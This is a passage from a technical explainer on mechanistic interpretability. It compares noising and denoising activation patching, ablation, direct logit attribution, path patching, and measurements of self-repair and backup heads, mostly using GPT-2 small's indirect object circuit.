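The direction of the patch affects how much of the circuit an experimenter recovers. Wang and colleagues' circuit has 26 heads. If an experimenter keeps the top 26 heads in each ranking, the noising list contains 19 of the circuit's heads and the denoising list contains 14, counting from the scores that Vaidyanathan and colleagues give for every head in the circuit. Together the two lists contain 23, but they also include more heads from outside the circuit, so the combined list is better as a set of candidates than as a finished answer. The three missing heads are the two negative name movers and L11H2, a backup head that favours the wrong name. All three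 have large negative effects in both directions, so a ranking by absolute size would have included them.

The sign of the interaction is not enough to identify a head's role. A negative sign fits a head whose work overlaps with that of others, and a positive sign together with a denoising effect near zero fits a head that needs others to be working. But the negative name movers also have positive interactions. L10H7 lowers the logit difference by 1.614 when its clean output is patched into the corrupted network and by 1.249 in the clean one, so the positive sign here means that the head lowers the logit difference less when the rest of the model is clean. L10H10 has a negative interaction, as might be expected of a backup, but its noising effect barely changes when the name movers are gone. Because the interaction is one number per head, it describes the head's relation to the rest of the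 model as a whole, and measuring relations between particular heads requires experiments that patch both.

The averages also hide a lot of variation between prompt pairs. For 22 of the 26 heads in the circuit, the standard deviation of the denoising effect is larger than the size of its mean. With 1,000 pairs the means are still precise, but a handful of prompts could easily give a different ranking of the heads.

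### How the distance between the prompts matters

The size of the interaction depends on how far the two prompts are from each other inside the model. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove a bound that makes this exact. Let *δM* be the change in the component's output between the corrupted and clean prompts, and *δB* the change in its bypass. Then:

*|interaction| ≤ (length of δM) × (length of δB) × (maximum curvature)*

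Curvature here is how quickly the slope of the logit difference changes as the residual stream changes. Formally, it is the norm of the matrix of second derivatives. The maximum is over the region of the residual stream that the four runs span.

The proof follows from the table of four runs. As *M*'s output moves gradually from its corrupted to its clean value, the total change in the logit difference is the denoising effect if the bypass stays corrupted and the noising effect if it stays clean. These totals can differ only if the slope along *M*'s path depends on the bypass's value. The second derivative measures that dependence, and integrating it over all intermediate values of *M* and the bypass gives the interaction.

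If the rest of the network were linear over that region, the curvature would be zero and both directions would give the same effect, however different the prompts. With some curvature, the difference between the two effects depends on how far apart the activations are on the two prompts. Suppose a network receives a sum *z* and outputs *z* + *z²*, and the component and the bypass each contribute 0 to the sum on the corrupted prompt and 1 on the clean one. The clean output is 2 + 4 = 6, and either part alone gives 1 + 1 = 2, so the denoising effect is 2 and the noising effect is 4. If each part contributes only 0.1 on the clean prompt, the denoising effect is 0.11 and the noising effect is 0.13, less than a fifth larger. Making both changes ten times smaller makes the interaction, which is the difference between the two effects, a hundred times smaller, from 2 to 0.02, while the denoising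 effect becomes only about eighteen times smaller.

The same relation appears in real tasks. Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared the two rankings of heads using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and around 0 when they are unrelated.

| Task and corrupted prompt | Model | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement, one word changed between singular and plural | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
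| Indirect object, name tokens swapped | GPT-2 small | 0.919 |
| Gender bias | GPT-2 small | 0.603 |
| Greater-than (complete "from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year), starting year changed to end in 01 | GPT-2 small | 0.513 |
| Indirect object, three unrelated names | GPT-2 small | 0.509 |
| Indirect object, three unrelated names | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |
| Greater-than, as above | GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |

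The direction of patching matters little on subject-verb agreement, but on the indirect object task in GPT-2 medium, a head's rank in one direction barely predicts its rank in the other.

A closer pair of prompts can make the rankings agree more but hide part of the circuit. When the corrupted prompt swaps the names, both prompts still contain a repeated name, so much of what the repetition-detecting heads contribute is the same in both runs and patching cannot reveal it. With this pair, noising leaves all four induction heads out of the top 26, including L5H5, which ranked second when the corrupted prompt had three unrelated names. In terms of the bound, a close pair shrinks *δM* for those heads, which reduces both their interaction and their measured importance.

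A prompt pair is therefore best understood as a choice of which information to vary. Heimersheim and Nanda list several corruptions of an indirect object sentence. Applied to the Mary and John prompt, they look like this:

| Names in the prompt | What changes | What patching can locate |
|---|---|---|
| Mary and John … John | Nothing (the clean prompt) | |
| Anna and Tom … Tom | The names, but not the pattern | Where the model represents which names they are |
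| Mary and John … Mary | The answer and its place in the sentence | Components that track either |
| John and Mary … Mary | The answer, but not its place | Components that track the answer's identity |
| Mary and John … Anna | No name repeats | Components specific to the indirect object task |
| Anna and Tom … Kate | All the names, and none repeats | All the components involved |

Comparing two such pairs can reveal more than either alone. If patching a head has an effect when both the answer's identity and its position change, but not when only its identity changes, the head probably tracks position. In the "Nobel Peace" model, replacing only "Nobel" or only "Peace" would show which component depends on which word.

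The corrupted prompt also affects what noising inserts. Suppose a name mover adds 2 to the logit difference by writing "Mary". If the replacement comes from a prompt whose answer is "John", the head writes "John" and subtracts 2, so the noising effect is 4 before any later component responds. If the replacement comes from a prompt with unrelated names, the head contributes roughly 0 to the logit difference, and the effect is 2. This second effect is close to that of removing the head's contribution, while the first also includes the effect of inserting the wrong answer.

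Heimersheim and Nanda recommend narrow changes between prompts for exploration. Narrow pairs help pin down what a component tracks, and they raise the typically low sensitivity of denoising and lower the typically high sensitivity of noising. To confirm a finished account, they recommend a wide range of prompts that vary everything the account mentions. The missing induction heads suggest that an experimenter who starts with a narrow pair should rule out a head that shows no effect only after a wider pair, patched in both directions, also shows none.

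### Why most compiled test models show no interaction

Researchers often test circuit-finding methods on transformers whose true mechanism they know. Tracr, a compiler from DeepMind researchers, makes such models by translating a short program into transformer weights, with no training. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured the interaction in all 129 Tracr programs in the InterpBench benchmark. In 99 of them, it was below 0.00001 for every component and every pair of inputs. In the other 30, it was zero in nearly half of the cases where the patch changed the output.

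This happens because Tracr gives each variable in the program its own directions in the residual stream, and each operation reads only the variables it needs. A patch to one variable therefore leaves most operations unaffected. An interaction can arise only when an operation combines the patched variable with something else that differs between the prompts, such as when it compares two counts. Otherwise, the effects of the component and the bypass add together.

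Noising and denoising give the same result in compiled models, so a method that uses only one direction can score perfectly on them and still miss the name movers or the induction heads in GPT-2. Success on compiled models shows that a method can recover a circuit when effects are additive, but they aren't additive in most head groups of the indirect object circuit.

### When one patch is enough but no single ablation is

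Patching and ablation can lead to opposite conclusions even when effects are additive. Khemais (2026) proves this in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* for a network with no backup heads and no interactions.

In this idealised network, several components each add a number to a score. Khemais calls these components carriers. The model gives one answer if the score is positive and another if it is negative. Patching a carrier replaces its value on the current input with its value on another input, so the score changes by the difference between the two values. Ablating a carrier removes its term from the sum, so the score changes by the carrier's own value on the current input. A carrier can have a large difference and a small value, or the reverse.

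Khemais constructs a family of cases in which every single patch flips the answer and no single ablation does. The smallest has two carriers:

| | Carrier 1 | Carrier 2 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input A | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Input B | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
| Input B, carrier 1 patched from A | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Input B, carrier 1 ablated | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

The patch raises the score on input B by 1.5, enough to make it positive. The ablation raises it by only 0.5, which doesn't change the answer. By symmetry, the same is true of carrier 2. An experimenter who only patched would conclude that each carrier controls the answer, while one who only ablated would conclude that the model can do without either one.

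The example also shows why whether the answer flips is a poor way to compare noising and denoising. With A as the clean input, denoising carrier 1 raises the score from −1 to 0.5, and noising it lowers the score from 2 to 0.5. Both change the score by 1.5, as they must when the interaction is zero. But only denoising flips the answer, because A's score of 2 is further from zero than the other input's score of −1. A continuous measure such as the logit difference avoids this false disagreement.

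Khemais looked for the same split in small transformers trained to look up values in a list. The prompt ended with a marker and a token. The marker indicated whether the token was the key to look up or a disguised version of it that the model had to decode. In one network, a search found that patching the MLP layer in the first block was enough by itself to switch the model between the two formats. The patch moved the output slightly past the target, with a median recovery score of 1.043 over 20 test pairs, and flipped the answer in 85% of cases. After Khemais ablated the weights feeding that layer, the model still answered 57% of the prompts in the tested format correctly.

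This is weaker evidence than the theorem. Ablating the component leaves 57% of answers correct, which is considerable damage, so the component is far from dispensable. The search also found only one sufficient component, so the result does not demonstrate the redundancy between carriers that the constructed example relies on. It supports the narrower claim that, in a trained network, patching a component can produce complete recovery even when ablating the same component does only partial damage.

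### Why a large denoising effect does not establish use

The signal *s* in the two-component network had a large denoising effect although the ordinary run barely used it. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) calls a component identified by such a patch a "control handle" and points out that other components may be equally good handles. It recommends testing in both directions as a practical step towards a claim about necessity. Even then, it may still be unclear whether the model relies on the component in its ordinary run.

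For example, *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues, 2026) trains two-layer transformers to copy either the first or the last token of a short string, inferring the rule from four worked examples in the prompt. In one version of the training, copy-last prompts made up 90% of the data at the start and fell gradually to half. When the researchers replaced the output of the second layer's attention with its average, these models' accuracy was only 2.06% on copy-first prompts but still 99.1% on copy-last prompts.

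Bruijns and colleagues then ran the models on prompts whose worked examples followed the wrong rule and restored clean activations one part at a time. Most of the copy-last behaviour came back through the second layer's MLP. Restoring the attention block's key input, which helps determine where its heads attend, also brought back part of the behaviour. The attention block can therefore help produce copy-last answers in a corrupted run, even though the model hardly needs it for those answers in a clean run.

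The attention route may be idle on ordinary copy-last prompts and become active only when the patch gives it a clean signal in an otherwise corrupted network. Alternatively, the route may carry some of the behaviour, and the MLP, which reads the attention block's output, may compensate when that output is removed. Accuracy could also stay at 99.1% even if the model had become much less certain of every correct answer. The researchers measured what each part writes towards the correct token, and the results favour the first explanation, because in these models the attention block wrote mainly for copy-first and the MLP for copy-last. A more direct test would remove the attention output while holding the MLP's output at its ordinary value.

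## Measuring a component's own contribution when others compensate

A component's *direct effect* is the part of its influence that reaches the output without passing through any later component. Researchers measure it by removing the component while keeping every later component at its ordinary output. If they let the later components respond, they measure the *total effect* instead. In the two-component network, removing P lowers the output by 2.0 if B stays at 0.2 and by 0.6 if B can respond.

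*Self-repair* is the gap between the two:

*self-repair = change in output with later components free − change with later components held*

For P this is −0.6 − (−2.0) = 1.4, which is how far B rises. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) applies the same definition to the logit of the correct next token. In its illustration, a head adds 0.5 to that logit, but removing the head lowers the logit by only 0.2, so the self-repair is about 0.3. If a helpful head has negative self-repair, later components did worse without it, which Rushing and Nanda treat as breakage.

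One patched run gives the total effect. The direct effect takes more care, and there are several ways to get it.

### Direct logit attribution

The model's last step makes direct effects easy to calculate. It normalises the final residual stream, which means dividing the vector by a measure of its size, and then multiplies by the unembedding matrix, which holds one direction for each token in the vocabulary. With the divisor fixed at its ordinary value, both operations are linear, so each logit is a sum with one term for each component. *Direct logit attribution* computes these terms:

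1. Run the model on the clean prompt. Store the component's output at the final position and the divisor of the final normalisation.
2. Divide the output by the divisor and apply the normalisation's learned weights.
3. Take the dot product with the right answer's unembedding direction minus the wrong answer's.

Gong and colleagues used this method to find that the three name movers contribute 2.52 of GPT-2 small's logit difference of 2.57. McGrath and colleagues show that the result equals the drop from setting the component to zero while holding everything else fixed, including the divisor. If the ablation instead uses an activation from another prompt, the experimenter must also subtract that activation's attribution, which is usually close to zero.

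The method assigns zero to any component that writes at an earlier position, because its output can reach the final position only through attention. The duplicate-token and induction heads in the indirect object circuit write at the second "John", so they score zero, although noising ranks several of them near the top.

The S-inhibition heads do write at the final position, but they mainly write a signal about which name to avoid. According to *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), the dominant part of that signal depends on whether the repeated name came first or second in the sentence. The signal changes where the name movers attend, so it needn't point towards "Mary" or "John" in the output. McGrath and colleagues found the same pattern in a larger model, where early layers had almost no direct effect but ablating them had large total effects.

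Attribution can also give a component too much credit, because its direct effect includes any part of its output that a later component cancels.

### Freezing later components

Freezing measures the direct effect by intervention:

1. Run the clean prompt and store every component's output.
2. Run the clean prompt again, replacing the chosen component's output.
3. When the computation reaches each later component, overwrite its output with the stored value.
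4. Compare the logit difference with that of the ordinary run.

If the experimenter also freezes the final divisor, the result equals direct logit attribution. Freezing has the advantage that it can be partial. Leaving one MLP layer free shows how much that layer compensates, and leaving only the divisor free shows how much of the compensation comes from normalisation.

Freezing assumes that the later components' ordinary outputs still make sense after the replacement, although that combination may never occur in an ordinary run. It also shares attribution's main limitation, which is that it misses the effects a component has through later components. If the experimenter freezes the name movers, for example, an S-inhibition head can no longer redirect their attention, and its measured effect almost disappears. A component with a direct effect of zero may therefore still contribute to the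 output of an ordinary run.

### Path patching

Path patching, which Wang and colleagues introduced in their work on the indirect object circuit, measures an effect that travels from one component, the sender, to a chosen input of another, the receiver. Suppose we want to know how much the S-inhibition head L7H9 matters through the query of the name mover L9H9:

1. Run the clean and corrupted prompts and store their activations.
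2. Run the clean prompt with L7H9 at its corrupted value and the other heads before L9H9 frozen at their clean values. Record the query that L9H9 computes.
3. Run the clean prompt once more, changing only L9H9's query to the recorded one.
4. Compare the logit difference with that of the ordinary run.

The freezing in step 2 stops L7H9 from affecting L9H9 through heads in layer 8. The experimenter has to decide whether the MLP layers in between count as part of the path. Step 3 involves a similar decision, because backup heads can still respond when L9H9 changes what it copies. To measure use in the ordinary run, the experimenter should freeze the backup heads as well.

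In the two-component network, P reaches the output both directly and through B. Changing P only where it enters the sum lowers the output by 2.0, and changing it only where B receives it raises the output by 1.4. These effects add up to the total effect of −0.6 because the output is a plain sum. In a network with nonlinear steps after the paths meet, the effects of separate paths may not add up to the total.

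Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior With Path Patching*, extend the method to any set of paths. They rewrite the network so that each path has its own copy of the input. Take a network with two layers, *f₀* and *f₁*, each of which adds its result to the stream. Written out in full, it is:

*output = x₁ + f₀(x₂) + f₁(x₃ + f₀(x₄))*

In an ordinary run, the four copies of *x* are the same. To test whether *f₁* depends on what *f₀* wrote, we change only *x₄*. If the output stays the same, the path from *x₄* through *f₀* to *f₁* doesn't matter on these inputs. Each extra layer doubles the number of paths, so we can test only the ones that a hypothesis singles out.

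An experimenter can score an explanation by listing the paths that are supposed to matter, feeding a different input to all the others, and measuring how much the output changes. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tried this on induction heads, which continue a repeated sequence by predicting "B" after "A B … A". In the simplest account, an earlier head records at each position which token came before. The induction head's key uses that record, while its query and value depend only on the tokens at their own positions.

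They tested the account in a two-layer attention-only transformer. The claim about the value input explained 64.1% of the induction heads' effect, the one about the key 53.3%, and the one about the query 48.7%, where 0% is no better than assuming that the heads do nothing. All three claims together explained 28.2%. The simplest account identified the right heads but left out most of the routes by which they get their inputs, and Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues went on to refine it.

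An explanation can score well on average but fail badly on a minority of inputs. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues suggest looking at those inputs separately, since the model may handle them through another mechanism.

### The Hydra effect in a 7-billion-parameter model

McGrath and colleagues wanted to automate ablation studies, and found self-repair when two measures of importance disagreed. They used a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepMind's language model Chinchilla. On 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about the sport Honus Wagner played, they measured each layer's direct effect on the logit of the model's top prediction. They then ablated the layer, using activations from 15 other prompts, and measured the total effect.

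Ablating a layer removes its own contribution and can also disrupt later components, so researchers expected the total effect to be at least as large as the direct effect. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller.

To see why, McGrath and colleagues recalculated every layer's direct effect after each ablation. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 greatly increased attention layer 20's direct effect on the answer, while most other attention layers hardly changed. Late MLP layers also suppressed the top prediction less than usual. They named the attention layers' response the *Hydra effect*, after the monster that grows new heads when one is cut off.

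Across all the prompts, compensation was most predictable at layer 23 of 32, where a linear fit on the ablated layer's direct effect explained 92% of the variance. After ablations in earlier layers, much of the compensation came from attention. By layer 23, nearly all of it came from MLP layers suppressing the predicted token less.

The study also tested an explanation for self-repair. Wang and colleagues had suggested that it results from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network and so might encourage redundancy. This Chinchilla model showed self-repair even though it was trained without dropout, so dropout isn't necessary for it. Dropout might still strengthen self-repair in models such as GPT-2.

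### Copy suppression

The negative name movers in GPT-2 small lower the logit of the right answer. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy et al., 2023) explains this seemingly odd behavior by examining what the head L10H7 does on general text. After "All's fair in love and", earlier components predict "love" again. L10H7 attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which makes "war" more probable.

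The head's weights fit this account. For 84.7% of tokens in the vocabulary, when the head attends to a token, that token is among the ten whose logits it lowers most. McDougall and colleagues then deleted everything the head does except copy suppression, keeping only the part of its output that lowers the logit of an attended token, and only for the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly. This preserved 76.9% of the head's effect on the model's predictions, on a scale where removing the head's direct effect altogether counts as 0%.

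On an indirect object prompt, the name movers predict "Mary", and L10H7 responds by pushing "Mary" down. Without the name movers, L10H7 has less to suppress and subtracts less, so the logit difference recovers part of its loss even if no other component takes over the name movers' role.

McDougall and colleagues calculated how much of the recovery comes from each later head by comparing its direct effect before and after the ablation. The two negative heads, L10H7 and L11H10, accounted for 39%. Backup heads work in a different way:

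| Head type | Response when name movers predict a name | Result of attending to that name |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | Attends to it more | Lowers its logit |
| Backup | Attends to it less | Raises its logit |

Removing the name movers reverses both responses, and both reversals help the right answer. L10H7 and most backup heads also respond to different signals. L10H7 responds largely to the unembedding direction of the predicted token. Removing that direction from the name movers' output made little difference to most backup heads, so these heads must respond mainly to something else the name movers write.

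The negative heads also compensate for each other. Once L10H7 has suppressed a token, L11H10 suppresses it less, so ablating L10H7 increases L11H10's suppression. Path patching helps here because an experimenter can block the route between the two heads and measure L10H7's other effects separately.

### Single heads on general text

The indirect object task is narrow, and McGrath and colleagues removed whole layers. Rushing and Nanda tested whether self-repair also appears when they removed a single head and ran the model on text like its training data. They ablated individual heads in several Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama models, using up to a million tokens from The Pile, a large text dataset. For most measurements, they kept only the 2% of tokens on which a head had its largest direct effect.

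Many heads in later layers showed self-repair in every model family tested. The repair was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. When a single head was removed, later components sometimes made up for almost none of its contribution and sometimes for more than all of it, in which case the model did better without the head. The results were no more consistent for single heads than for layers.

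Some of the repair came from the final normalisation. Let *S* be the divisor in the ordinary run and *S′* the divisor after the ablation. If nothing else responds, then:

*change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × ordinary logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect*

Components often write in similar directions, so removing one tends to shorten the residual stream. This shrinks the divisor, which scales up the contributions that remain. Suppose the correct token has a logit of 10, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and *S/S′* is 1.02. The first term adds 0.2 and the second subtracts 0.51, for a net loss of 0.31. The 2% change in the divisor has offset 0.19, more than a third of the head's contribution.

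For one head of the 160-million-parameter Pythia model, the normalisation divisor shrank on 91% of the selected tokens under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation, so Rushing and Nanda advise against zero ablation. They also suggest freezing the normalisation or using path patching, which keeps the network closer to its ordinary state.

Averaged over many layers, normalisation made up for around 30% of a head's direct effect. The percentage is a share of the direct effect, although Rushing and Nanda sometimes describe it as a share of self-repair. They capped each token's value between 0 and 100% because the raw ratios were often extreme. They recommend treating the figure as a sign that the mechanism matters rather than as a precise estimate.

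Another part of the repair came from neurons in the MLP layers. Suppose a head adds 1.0 to a logit, and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing the head also removes the neuron's response, so the logit falls by only 0.3. Rushing and Nanda call this *anti-erasure*. The head's direct effect is 1.0 and its total effect is 0.3. Both describe the ordinary run correctly, because the head does add 1.0 and the logit ends up only 0.3 higher than it would without the head.

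A few neurons often accounted for much of this repair. In Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons in each MLP layer, a single neuron in the last layer made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in more than 40% of cases. The important neurons changed with the prompt. When Rushing and Nanda ablated one Pythia head, no neuron was among the ten largest contributors to the repair on more than 16% of the tokens. They gave no overall share for anti-erasure because small changes in the set-up could alter the figure and because many other neurons made small changes that largely cancelled out.

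They concluded that self-repair probably has no single mechanism. They speculated that it occurs because several heads may be able to do the same job. The earliest head would do the job and write a signal that it is done, and later heads would respond to whatever still needs doing. In support, they pointed out that the backup name movers copy names on other kinds of text without any ablation.

### Whether damage switches compensation on

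These studies compared a later component's output before and after an ablation, which cannot show how the component responds to smaller changes in the upstream signal. It might do nothing new until most of that signal is gone. Or it might respond in proportion to every change in the signal, including the small ones that occur from prompt to prompt, in which case an ablation just produces an unusually large response.

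Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue for a proportional response. Instead of deleting the upstream component, which they call the core, they change its activation in steps. Let *a* be its value on one prompt and *a′* its value on a matched prompt with the opposite answer. With *m* as the midpoint of the two and Δ = *a′* − *a*, the dose λ sets the activation to:

*a(λ) = m − (λ/2)Δ*

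A dose of +1 is the ordinary run, 0 is the midpoint, where the core no longer favours either answer, and −1 is a full swap to the other prompt's value. The two-component network shows why the intermediate doses matter. The last column gives an alternative version of B that stays at 0.2 until P falls below 0.5:

| Dose λ | P | B in the original network | B as a switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
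| +½ | 1.5 | 0.55 | 0.2 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| −½ | 0.5 | 1.25 | 0.2 |
| −1 | 0 | 1.6 | 1.6 |

Noising P gives the same result in both versions. Intermediate doses are needed to show that the original B follows the line 0.9 − 0.7λ and that its slope is already −0.7 in the ordinary run.

Any ablation can be placed on this axis, because setting the core to a value *v* gives the dose 2(*m* − *v*)/Δ. For mean ablation, the dose averages about 0 over a balanced set of prompts, but it can be extreme on pairs where Δ is small. For resample ablation, the dose depends on the prompt that supplied the replacement. A prompt with the same answer changes little, while one with the opposite answer produces a full swap. Some of the noise in earlier studies may therefore come from experimenters unknowingly giving different doses on different prompts.

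### The straight-line law and its test

Ahmad and colleagues ran the experiment on four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families. Each model classified factual statements as true or false, and each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact asserted. In every model, one or two neurons accounted for a little over half of the logit difference between the two verdicts, and these neurons served as the core.

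They then looked at how later *directions* responded. A direction here is a small unit, such as an MLP neuron or one output channel of an attention head. To measure a direction's contribution at a given dose, they ran the dosed model twice, once unchanged and once with the direction's activation replaced with its activation on the partner prompt, whose core had received the mirror-image dose. The contribution is how much this replacement lowers the logit difference in favour of the correct verdict. Because later components can respond to the replacement, the method doesn't depend on direct logit attribution, which Ahmad and colleagues say becomes less reliable further from the output.

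Their proposed law is a straight line:

*contribution at dose λ = own + γλ*

The slope γ describes how strongly the core's signal affects the verdict through that direction. The intercept, *own*, is what the direction contributes when the core is neutral. A direction with a negative slope is called a *counterweight*, because it helps the verdict more as the core helps less, and one with a positive slope is called a *relay*.

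In Mistral, one counterweight neuron has an intercept of −0.40 and a slope of −0.40 on true statements, so it pushes against the correct verdict by about 0.8 in the ordinary run. The push falls to 0.4 at the midpoint and is close to zero after a full swap. This weakening opposition would count as compensation in an ablation study, although the neuron never supports the verdict anywhere in that range.

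Of 81 directions that the cores could reach, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. Seven others had slopes indistinguishable from zero, and six narrowly missed the statistical threshold. The 68 slopes are evidence that those directions respond dependably to the core, but they do not by themselves show that the response follows a straight line, because the criterion tested only the slope.

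Ahmad and colleagues found evidence for straightness by fitting each line at doses +1, 0 and −1, then testing it on new runs at +½ and −½. The lines predicted the new averages with a typical error of 9% of each direction's range and explained 65% to 91% of the variance, depending on the model.

The new doses lie between the old ones, so any smooth curve would predict the responses fairly well. A slightly bent curve and interpolation between neighbouring measurements both predicted them better than the line did. The test is evidence against a sharp switch at the same dose on every prompt, but weaker evidence against switches at different doses on different prompts, because their average could also look smooth. Beyond a full swap, where the core takes values more extreme than either prompt produces, the responses level off and the line no longer predicts them.

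The models' weights provide some support for the law. Ahmad and colleagues compared the vector that the core writes with the weights through which each later direction reads the stream. Directions with closer alignment tended to have steeper slopes in all four models, with rank correlations from 0.55 to 0.82. Alignment did not predict the slope's sign, and it correlated with a direction's ordinary contribution about as strongly as with the steepness of its slope.

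Normalisation accounted for at most 4.5% of the change in contribution in the three directions checked, one each from Llama, Gemma and Qwen. Rescaling also can't turn opposition into support, as happened with some directions at large enough doses. Rushing and Nanda's larger figure is compatible with this result because they deleted components, which usually reduces the residual stream's norm, whereas a swap puts another activation in the core's place.

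### The same experiment on the indirect object circuit

The main experiment covers one task, and Ahmad and colleagues chose directions whose output weights point to words such as "true", "false" or "wrong". Directions without such readable weights might behave differently, so the team repeated the experiment on the indirect object circuit in GPT-2 small, where other researchers had already chosen the heads. The core was the two name movers in layer 9, L9H6 and L9H9. Ten heads of the circuit lie in later layers.

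Seven of the ten heads followed the law, and all seven were counterweights. L10H7, the copy suppression head, had the steepest slope at −0.886, followed by the backup L11H2 at −0.127. Two backups, L10H1 and L10H6, showed no clear response. For L10H1, this agrees with the noising results of Vaidyanathan and colleagues, in which its effect barely changed after they ablated the name movers.

The remaining head, L11H10, had a curved response that fell and then rose. Much of the core's influence reaches it through L10H7, which was free to change. When Ahmad and colleagues included L10H7 in the core, L11H10's response became nearly straight and its slope almost quadrupled. L10H7, also a counterweight, had been masking L11H10's response. A component that seems not to compensate may therefore do so once the experimenter freezes the components between it and the core.

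### Opposition between layers without any ablation

Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found standing opposition on a larger scale, in ordinary runs with nothing altered. They compared what successive layers add to the residual stream over about 100,000 tokens of text. In five of seven model families, a layer tended to reverse part of what the previous layer had written. The average cosine similarity between the two was about −0.2, where 0 means unrelated directions and −1 means exact opposites.

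They then multiplied one layer's output by factors between 0 and 2. The next layer's opposition grew roughly in proportion, similar to the linear relationships that Ahmad and colleagues found. Patrawala and colleagues also calculated how the next layer would respond to an infinitesimal change in the earlier layer's output. It would almost completely cancel changes along some of the output's main directions and reinforce changes along others.

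The calculation for small changes is better evidence than any deletion that a response is always active, because a tiny change doesn't do enough damage to switch one on. But it describes vectors in the residual stream, not the model's answers. The pattern was also absent from GPT-2, so it can't explain the backup heads in that model's indirect object circuit.

### What "dormant" can still mean

Researchers often describe a backup as dormant, meaning it has no influence on the ordinary run and becomes active only under an intervention. The dose results separate two meanings of the term. A component can make no net contribution in the ordinary run, or it can fail to respond to the upstream signal until most of that signal is gone.

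A neuron in layer 24 of Mistral appears dormant in the ordinary run because its response to the core cancels what it contributes from other sources. Its fitted intercept is 0.095 and its slope is −0.093, so its net contribution is about 0.002, and removing it would change almost nothing. After a full swap of the core, the fitted line gives a contribution of 0.188.

Most of the compensating directions that Ahmad and colleagues measured already respond in ordinary runs, so they are not dormant. They still have latent capacity because an ablation pushes that response further than ordinary prompts usually would, as when B rises from 0.2 to 1.6. Ahmad and colleagues say their results don't rule out a component that has almost no coupling to the core in the ordinary run and becomes active only after an ablation.

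To test whether a later component is dormant in the ordinary run, an experimenter can replace the upstream component's output with a mixture of its clean and corrupted values, starting with a small corrupted share and increasing it. If the later component's contribution changes from the first step, it was already responding in the ordinary run. If its contribution stays flat until the clean signal is mostly gone and then rises, on individual prompts as well as on average, the component can fairly be called dormant.

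## Finding components that take over when the main ones are removed

The dose test is for components the experimenter already suspects are backups. Wang and colleagues had candidates because they knew the three name movers and could observe other heads after removing them all. With a less familiar behaviour, the experimenter has to search for backups. The simplest search, which scores components one at a time in the intact model, can miss them.

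### Why scores from the intact model can miss a backup

Gong and colleagues prove this with an invented network that contains a backup *b* and an irrelevant component *n*:

*output = q + (1 − q) × b*

Here *q* is 1 while the main components are present and 0 once the experimenter removes them. Components *b* and *n* both have an activation of 1, and ablating either one sets its activation to 0. The formula does not include *n*, so *n* never affects the output.

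In the ordinary run, *q* is 1, which multiplies *b* by zero. Ablating either *b* or *n* leaves the output at 1, and the slope of the output with respect to either activation is zero. The two components also have the same activation, so any score built from activation, slope and ablation effect must rank them equally. After the experimenter removes the main components, *b* keeps the output at 1. Ablating *b* as well lowers the output to 0, while ablating *n* still changes nothing.

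The proof covers only those three quantities. A score could also use a component's attention pattern, or how its activity varies with that of other components, and either might distinguish *b* from *n*. The proof also doesn't cover denoising, which runs the model on the corrupted prompt. If *q* and *b* are both 0 on that prompt, copying in the clean value of *b* raises the output from 0 to 1. But denoising still misses a backup that writes nothing in the ordinary run, while removing the main components reveals both kinds of backup.

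### Conditional co-ablation

Gong and colleagues turn this into a search method called conditional co-ablation. The experimenter specifies the main components, such as the three name movers, and every other component is a candidate backup.

1. Run the intact model and store its logits.
2. Ablate each candidate alone and record how the logits change.
3. Ablate the whole main set together and store the resulting logits as a new baseline.
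4. With the main set still ablated, ablate each candidate again and record the change from the new baseline.
5. For each candidate, subtract the size of the change in step 2 from the size of the change in step 4. Rank the candidates by the result.

The subtraction separates backups from components that matter all the time. A component with a large effect in both conditions scores near zero.

To measure the size of a change, let *vᵢ* be the change in the logit of token *i*, *pᵢ* the token's probability in the ordinary run, and *v̄* the average change weighted by those probabilities. Then:

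*size = Σ pᵢ (vᵢ − v̄)²*

This score is a variance, averaged over prompts. It is unaffected by shifts that move all logits equally, and it gives most weight to tokens to which the model assigned high probability. The experimenter does not have to specify a right answer, so the score reflects any change in the model's predictions, including changes unrelated to the behaviour under study.

### Growth as a sum of interactions

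In the two-component network with P and B, removing P causes damage of 0.6, removing B causes 0.2, and removing both causes 2.2. The *interaction* of the pair is the joint damage minus the separate damages, or 2.2 − 0.6 − 0.2 = 1.4. This exactly equals the growth in B's effect when P is removed, from 0.2 to 1.6, provided the experimenter uses signed changes rather than their magnitudes.

When the main set has several components, a candidate's growth equals the sum of all interactions between the candidate and one or more main components. Gong and colleagues prove this for a main set of any size. With three name movers, the sum has seven terms: three between the candidate and one name mover, three between the candidate and two name movers, and one among all four heads. Removing the main set once gives the total without measuring the individual terms, though terms of opposite sign can cancel.

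The pair interaction is a component's effect after its partner is removed minus its effect before. Redundancy makes this difference positive, whereas it makes the single-component interaction term (the noising effect minus the denoising effect) negative.

| Relation between components | Single-component interaction | Pair interaction |
|---|---|---|
| Either can do the other's job | Negative | Positive |
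| One needs the other's output | Positive | Negative |

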